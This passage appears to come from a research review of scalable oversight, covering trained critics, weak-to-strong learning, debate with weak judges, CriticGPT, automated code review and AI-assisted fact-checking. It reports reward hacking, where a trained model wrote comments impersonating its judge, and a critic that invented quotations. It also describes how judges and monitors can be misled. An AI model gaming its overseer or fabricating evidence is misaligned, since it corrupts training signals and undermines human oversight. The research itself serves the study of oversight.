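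With this training, critiques from Llama 2 7B raised accuracy on GSM8K to 64.31%, about 10 points higher than unaided revision. The trained critics also helped the much larger Llama 3 70B revise better than it did alone. Critics trained on a judge's preferences between critiques, without regard to the revisions, made Llama 3 70B do worse than it did with no critique.

Grading how good a critique looks seems to be a poor way to find a useful one. Human evaluators preferred the critiques of a trained 8-billion-parameter critic to those of Llama 3 70B in 66.0% of cases, and preferred Llama's in 15.5%. The gap was smaller for the resulting revisions, at 43.0% to 23.5%. Evaluators often chose the trained critic's comments for their constructive suggestions or detailed revision steps, which go beyond the general direction that Jin and colleagues would ask of a weak overseer.

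The judge that supplied the rewards had 72 billion parameters, so the critics learned from a stronger model's judgments. But when Yu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter base critic make the comparisons itself, training worked about as well. A weak overseer may therefore be able to compare two finished answers, at least on the everyday tasks in this experiment.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter code critic by rewarding it when the revised program passed its tests. Once trained, the critic worked without running tests. The paper then paired it with GPT-4o, which was stronger than the critic on CodeContests, a set of hard competition programming problems.

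| Critic, after five rounds of revision | CodeContests problems solved by GPT-4o | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 20.61% | – | – |
| The 32-billion-parameter critic, untrained | 19.52% | 5.21% | 6.30% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.61% | 3.39% | 3.39% |
| The same critic, trained | 25.45% | 7.88% | 3.03% |

All figures are shares of the full problem set. Training the critic turned a small loss into a gain of almost 5 points, partly because GPT-4o then broke fewer correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, however, the untrained critic helped slightly more than the trained one, and on MBPP+, which has easier problems, no critic made much difference.

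Xie and colleagues also show that a critic can judge programs well without giving much useful advice. An earlier version of their critic, trained to imitate critiques written with the test results in view, told correct programs from incorrect ones about as well as the final version did (68.6 versus 69.1 out of 100). But its critiques raised the accuracy of the critic's own base model only from 7.88% to 8.36%, while the final version's critiques raised it to 11.76%.

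A critic can also improve its advice by reading the program's test results. The base model solved 8.97% of the problems when it revised directly from the test report, and 11.76% when it first wrote a critique based on the report. It also solved 11.76% with critiques from the trained critic, which worked without access to the report.

Other work supports training critics on revisions but suggests that critics help less as the gap in ability grows. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter critic improved a 72-billion-parameter model, but less than it improved smaller ones. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded its critic for judging the solution correctly and for producing a better revision. The critic also learned to find the faulty step in a solution without training on step labels.

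The effect of advice also depends on how the stronger model uses it. In a writing experiment, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gave identical critiques to models of different sizes, and the larger models followed them more closely and improved more. Critiques from larger critics got better ratings but did not reliably lead to larger gains. This is encouraging for an overseer who knows less than the model, but a model that readily follows advice will also follow bad advice. When a critic sent notes to coding agents in *Opera* (2026), the notes more often turned failures into successes for the stronger agents, but also more often turned successes into failures.

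### Learning from weak labels

The usual alternative to a weak critic is a weak labeller. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on the predictions of a weaker one, mistakes included, and asked whether the student could outperform its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised only by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the difference between them. The usual measure is

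performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and training on true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent shortfall compared with training on true labels, and a method meant to reduce it by identifying which weak labels to trust.

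*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that good results are hard to get and vary widely. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. One method trained the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. The best of the four recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days on the problem and found a method that recovered 0.97. However, when Wen and colleagues adapted another of the agents' best methods to a larger model and Anthropic's production training, it improved results by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

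These experiments use verdicts as labels and rely on the student to overcome the teacher's mistakes. Debate is meant to make the verdicts more accurate.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

In debate, strong models argue about an answer and a weaker overseer decides whether it is right. These roles are nearly the reverse of those in Jin and colleagues' experiments, because in debate the strong model writes the critique and the weak one reads it.

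The best evidence that this improves a weak model's verdicts comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and each side then gets another turn. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend a position it would not choose, whereas earlier experiments often required this. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution.

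The tests were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 70% of the solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debaters / judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy / debate |
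|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and in all three the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the mistake that matters most in training because it rewards the reasoning behind that solution, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt that raised the baseline.

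Debate sometimes failed even when the debater and judge differed greatly in ability. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. The experiment had only five pairings, and a better critic and a judge who checked its criticism were either both present or both missing, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone.

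Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Without the later turns, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. The opening could contain an input on which a program failed, or an example that contradicted the proposed rule for a puzzle. It gave the judge both a verdict and something specific to check, so it also worked as a pointer. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems to match the extra computation did not close the gap.

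In the successful pairings, the judges' accuracy was within 3 points of the critics', so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A judge is useful when the overseer cannot trust the critic, but nothing in this experiment gave the critic an incentive to mislead.

Results from another form of debate, where each side has to defend an assigned claim, are less favourable to weak models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be chance. Combining the verdicts of several models did not reliably help either. (Human judges did improve, and a later section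 looks at people who read opposed arguments.)

### When the strong model learns to persuade the judge

When a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the strong model can earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests whether a critic can limit this. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to solve competition mathematics, and its only reward for correctness came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

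Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to write comments impersonating the judge in its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between that and training with the judge alone. The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because an overseer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training with the judge alone.

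The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Caps of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the model that wrote the solution reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, but they were not training the critic to win.

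Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the true answers, and it quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

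## Model-written critiques that direct human code reviewers

The weak judges in the debate experiments were models, but people who grade answers for training face the same problem when answers are too long or specialized for them to check. A model-written critique can show them where to look. Their grades then train the model that wrote the answers, so a critique that misleads a grader can also make the training signal wrong.

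In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested the idea on summaries, some of which contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately hidden. Reviewers who saw up to eight model-written critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The critiques that reviewers gave were valid about as often with help (71%) as without (73%). Reviewers with help also rated model-written summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

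### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family that read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then quoted passages from the answer and commented on each. The quotation points to the problem, and the comment usually explains it and may suggest a correction.

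In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check, pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass, and suggested a safer function. It also described opening files in read-only mode as a possible vulnerability, which greatly overstated the importance of a minor choice.

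Reviewers have trouble grading critiques like these, because someone who cannot find the bug also cannot tell whether a critique has found it. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert bugs deliberately, which gave the critiques something like an answer key. The training worked as follows:

1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's programs to add a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, an existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
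2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether each critique names the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, raises trivial complaints or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
3. The critic then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward model based on the overall ratings.

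CriticGPT thus learned to point to bugs from contractors' ratings of whole critiques. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to check the critiques against. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because the ratings for those programs were noisier.

### Coverage against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the naturally occurring problems. McAleese and colleagues added a search that let them adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

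The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage and samples four versions of the critique. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and makes the critic add another quotation to each, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. The second is selected if the bonus per quoted passage is above 0.2, because its three extra passages then add more than the 0.6 it loses in reward. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques therefore catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

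In the standard setting, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help human graders most. To find out, they would have had to collect a set of human labels for each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

### What the critiques caught

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. But an earlier reviewer had already caught all of these errors, so the result doesn't show how CriticGPT does on errors that people miss. The inserted bugs were harder to spot. CriticGPT caught many more of them than the paid reviewers did, although it was trained mainly on bugs of this kind.

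The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mostly to writing fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.

CriticGPT also found problems in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". A second reviewer read each flagged answer with its critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

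The difference between 24% and 6% combines two effects. CriticGPT selected which answers to recheck, and its critique pointed the reviewer to possible problems. The selection alone could have raised the figure, since flagged answers were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms.

In another experiment, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of reviewers working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by judging what CriticGPT had flagged.

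McAleese and colleagues also trained some models only to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest one was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model can therefore point to a fault in a program that a similar model trained to give verdicts would approve. Saunders and colleagues had found signs of the reverse, where models recognized that a summary was flawed but failed to explain the flaw.

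### Whether human verdicts improve

Finding more problems does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. To test this, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two programs for a difficult competition problem, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. They suspect the critic was too weak for bugs this subtle.

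CriticGPT still invented bugs at a high rate. The researchers tested it on short programs, not multi-file projects. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, which no single quotation could locate, or test whether labels from assisted reviewers would train a better model. They warn that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the labels, which could make training worse.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured how accurately people answered exam questions. People who worked alone answered 43.75% of 64 hard mathematics questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 68.75% when they could compare two solutions by Qwen2.5-72B, and to 70.31%, only one more correct answer, when they also saw the model's critiques of those solutions. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy to 65.62%. Critiques helped more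 on English reading questions with a smaller model, raising accuracy from 59.38% to 67.19%.

### Reviewers who stay on the marked lines

A list of comments may also discourage reviewers from looking elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers small programs with planted problems, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors. The developers reviewed the code from scratch, started from a review by ChatGPT, or started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

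| Starting point | Planted problems found | Average time | Distinct lines with comments, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 42 minutes | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept 89% of the issues it raised but found no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone. The additional issues they reported were mostly minor. ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very few. If they had searched as well as developers did alone, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have found roughly 70%. The reviews seem to have replaced part of the developers' search.

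The complete review removed this problem because it left no planted faults to find, but it didn't save time, because developers still had to check each comment. The time differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. The study had 24 reviews in each condition and used a model that is now old, so it may not predict how developers work with current tools.

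Evidence from industry is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Developers acted on many of the automatic comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

OpenAI built its later reviewer for everyday use and prioritized fewer false alarms over wider coverage. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT, whose search Trębacz designed, "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI trained this new reviewer as part of its coding model GPT-5-Codex. The reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and both abilities help it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

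The reviewer should make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to another 10 minutes, through distraction and lost trust. If catching a real bug would save an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If catching a style problem would save only 6 minutes, the chance has to be above 94%.

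Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for automatic checks that score a model's code during training. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no person has to read the alarms. The team therefore advises against using the same system for training and for human review.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, the figure was 46%. These figures measure usefulness only roughly, because authors may change code to satisfy a comment that is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. (The next section compares how different forms of assistance affect over-reliance.)

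A model reviewer may also be worse at checking code written by models, which is the code that most needs checking. When the researchers reduced the computation available to the reviewer, its ability to find known problems fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it may have overlooked some of the same problems both times.

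Meta has tried ranking the places in a code change that most need human attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called Spotlight on 208 code changes in which human reviewers had found real problems. In 9.8% of these changes, one of Spotlight's top five findings was in the right place, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. FLARE's ten most suspicious lines included the faulty one far more often, but the programs it was tested on were only a few dozen lines long.

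Spotlight recognized 58.2% of the changes with known problems as faulty, against 23.9% for the existing reviewer. But it also raised more false alarms. If the overall scores are simple averages, Spotlight flagged about 38% of the 90 changes without known problems, and the existing reviewer about 5%. The low rate for finding the right place may understate both tools' accuracy, because a real bug that the human reviewers had missed counted as an error.

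The existing reviewer also directed people toward less important matters. Security accounted for 19.1% of the human comments but 2.0% of the AI comments, while best practices and coding standards accounted for 7.2% of the human comments and 30.8% of the AI comments. If reviewers concentrate on the lines a tool marks, as they did in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, this imbalance could lead them to miss security problems.

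Meta then let some authors approve their own changes with help from Spotlight and two related tools. Developers later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to the self-reviewed changes. Authors chose whether to take part. Only 78 a week completed the process, so the difference in reversals may be due to chance.

### What a flawed critique costs in training

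*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the quality of critiques affects a model trained on them. A model drafts a detailed description of a short video, and a trained expert writes a critique of it. The model then revises the description, and the expert adjusts the critique until the revised description is fully accurate. Unlike with CriticGPT, a person writes the critique and a model uses it.

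The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for video and text, on the captions, the critiques and labels showing which caption was better. They then repeated the training with critiques that language models had made worse by introducing an error, removing a fix or leaving out one of the expert's corrections. Where the original critique said that a man was wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version said blue, and the version without a fix said only that he was not wearing white.

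| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picks the better caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| One point made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| One point left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Expert critiques before a second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

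The caption and critique scores measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference text. Random guessing would pick the better caption half the time.

Making critiques inaccurate did the most harm on all three measures, although it usually changed only one point in a critique. It lowered the model's accuracy at picking the better caption by 42.7 percentage points, compared with 33.2 for leaving out a point and 22.6 for removing the fixes. Inaccurate critiques also brought almost no improvement in caption score over the 12.0 of a model trained only on the finished captions.

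Removing the fixes comes close to reducing each critique to a pointer. The resulting caption score of 13.4 was only slightly higher than the score from training without critiques, which suggests that most of the benefit for captions depended on the fixes. But the comparison is imperfect because the procedure replaced critiques that contained only suggestions with a statement that the caption was accurate, which was sometimes false. The same happened to critiques with a single point in the incomplete condition. The critique score also favours full critiques, because the reference texts contain fixes.

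These results seem to conflict with the advice from Trębacz and colleagues to tolerate false alarms in training, but the models in the two cases use critiques differently. The video model learned to reproduce the critiques, errors included, while a coding model only receives a score from its checker. A checker can still give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that training a reward model only on the correctness of its verdicts can lead it to write wrong critiques. To address this, the paper adds a reward for agreeing with the main points of human critiques.

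Cen and colleagues criticize earlier datasets because many of their critiques don't suggest a fix, including 47% of the summary critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected. That objection applies to teaching a model to write better captions or critiques. But a human reviewer who only has to grade a summary may not need a fix, because knowing what is wrong can be enough to lower the grade.

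## Fact-checkers shown evidence or shown a judgment

A comment on a line of code usually tells the reviewer both where to look and that something is wrong there, so it is hard to tell which part affects the reviewer's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came closer to separating the two. They gave groups of fact-checkers different parts of the same AI fact-check and measured how often each group judged a sentence correctly.

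The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the right answer. The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations of fact-checking. For a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, its output had these parts:

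| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Search queries, each with about five web pages and a snippet from each |
| Selected evidence | Quotations stating that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | 58.8 mg is more than a day's requirement, so strawberries are a good source |
| Judgment | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

The selected evidence is similar to a pointer, because it directs people to particular passages but includes no judgment of whether the sentence is right. It also supplies facts, so it helps more than an instruction to check the vitamin C figure.

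### Sending the uncertain cases to people

On its own, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people with no special training averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people reached 80.6%. People could still improve the result if they judged only the sentences the AI was likely to get wrong.

To find these sentences, Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each one and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The AI's confidence was the share of these runs that agreed with the most common judgment. For example, if the AI judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, its confidence was 61%. People decided the sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's judgment stood for the rest.

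This rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3%, or about 30 more sentences. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Routing by confidence also leaves many errors unchecked. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Even if people had made no mistakes on the 280 sentences they received, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

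### Ten groups, ten kinds of help

The main experiment had ten groups, with an average of 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and eight saw different combinations of the AI's output. The last group saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite judgments. Everyone could search the web, and the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be misleading.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the main combinations. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the unassisted group.

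| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | AI's judgment was right | AI's judgment was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Judgment alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgment and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | Worse |
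| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but its appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other two figures in that row.)

Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right, didn't lower it when the AI was wrong, and raised it overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgment helped more when the AI was right, but these raters' overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they scored only about 45% when it was wrong, much worse than they would have done on those sentences without the AI.

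The better kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability a, people's accuracy is about 79.3a + 64(1 − a) percent with evidence and about 86a + 45(1 − a) percent with the fuller output. The two are equal when a is about 0.74. On the 280 sentences, a was only 0.605, which favours evidence. On sentences where the AI is right 95% of the time, the fuller output would probably help people more, but the AI alone would do better than either group.

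The overall advantage of evidence is less certain than it may appear from the table. Its gain of 6 points over no assistance had a p-value of 0.023, but the experiment compared nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about one time in five. Scores with evidence were also not significantly higher than with search results alone or the fuller output. The harm from combining reasoning with judgments is much better established, with p-values below 0.001.

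Showing a judgment alone did not produce significant over-reliance, perhaps because an unexplained "inaccurate" gives people little reason to abandon their own view. The estimated effect was still negative, so a smaller harm remains possible. Adding a confidence score made the harm significant, even though the score was reported honestly and was low on these sentences.

Search results alone did not help either, so the useful part of the AI's work may have been selecting the relevant quotations. None of the assistance saved time, and people spent longest on each sentence when they had only search results. The two opposed fact-checks were twice as long as the next longest version, and raters may have ignored them.

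### How to measure over-reliance

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it by comparing the accuracy of assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged. Counting how often assisted raters agreed with the AI's wrong judgments would have exaggerated its influence, because unassisted raters also got 38.5% of these sentences wrong. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher with evidence, which could be chance, and about 16 points lower with output that included reasoning and a judgment.

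They also measured under-reliance, which is how often people are wrong when the AI is right, and found some in every group. When the AI was right, people who saw the reasoning and judgment were still wrong 14% of the time, and people who saw only the evidence were wrong 21% of the time.

This method sorts sentences by whether the AI's final judgment was right, without assessing the evidence. The AI might have found a sound source and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a person reading the same quotation could still get the answer right. The results therefore show that evidence did no harm when the AI's *judgment* was wrong, but not what happens when the evidence is misleading.

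Paying for accuracy did not remove over-reliance on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their sentences right. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment still did significantly worse than unassisted raters with the same bonus. With the bonus, raters shown evidence no longer did significantly better than unassisted raters.

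### What selected evidence can leave out

The way the AI's evidence was chosen could mislead raters. For each sentence, the system kept only the runs that agreed with the AI's most common judgment and showed raters the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. When the judgment was wrong, raters saw quotations from a run that had reached the wrong conclusion. A program guaranteed that every quotation matched its source word for word, but no program checked whether the quotations fairly represented the sources.

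A claim from another fact-checking experiment shows how an accurate quotation can mislead. A widely shared image quoted a passage as saying that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy used to build it. The original passage said this about badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of AI judges, calls this cherry-picking, meaning that the claim is literally true but omits context that would change the impression it gives.

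People can check a quotation by opening its source, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. AI judges have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a model to find faults in AI-written clinical notes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the methods scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from clean ones, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the faults were omissions. Even the best method was close to guessing when the full note stated a fact twice and only one mention was removed.

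The raters in the evidence group were partly protected against omissions because they also saw search results the AI had not quoted. But the AI had also written the search queries, so a source it never looked for would not appear in the results.

### The benefit disappears with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people shown evidence, so that they could take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combined with the AI's judgments on the rest, they brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when sentences were routed to unassisted people. However, the unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study, whereas many of the people who saw evidence in this later round could have taken part before.

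A later round suggests that practice accounts for much of this difference. Unassisted raters averaged 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 sentences, they averaged 74.1%, slightly more than the evidence group had scored in the main experiment. With these more experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

The fullest output, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the difference from unassisted raters was not significant. Help that suits beginners may therefore need to change, or be withdrawn, as they improve.

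### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence can help only if people read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the source of the windmill example, gave 208 people eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI verdict, a confidence score and two documents that people could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

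Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to sources on other websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. But explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 57% when the verdict was explained and 55% when the uncertainty was explained.

Reading less of the evidence did not clearly make people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. They used its wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences could be due to chance. The explanations quoted the evidence and described how it related to the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that this helps people notice inconsistencies and flawed arguments,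 whereas the explanations that misled people in earlier studies were summaries arguing for a conclusion.

Warren and colleagues showed everyone the AI's verdict and let everyone open the evidence, so their experiment can't measure how much harm the verdict did or how much the evidence prevented. Their task also encouraged people to focus on the AI. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's output, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute time limit.

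The evidence also influenced people in ways that had little to do with its quality. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was credible. An AI that selected passages with statistics could therefore seem more reliable than it was.

### Two candidate answers on harder tasks

Fact-checking single sentences is a narrow test of oversight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing and assistance on 1,886 questions about science, long stories, logic, web research and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were experienced online workers but not experts in the subjects.

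On the 952 questions used to test routing, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of unassisted people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have added only about 9 points. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

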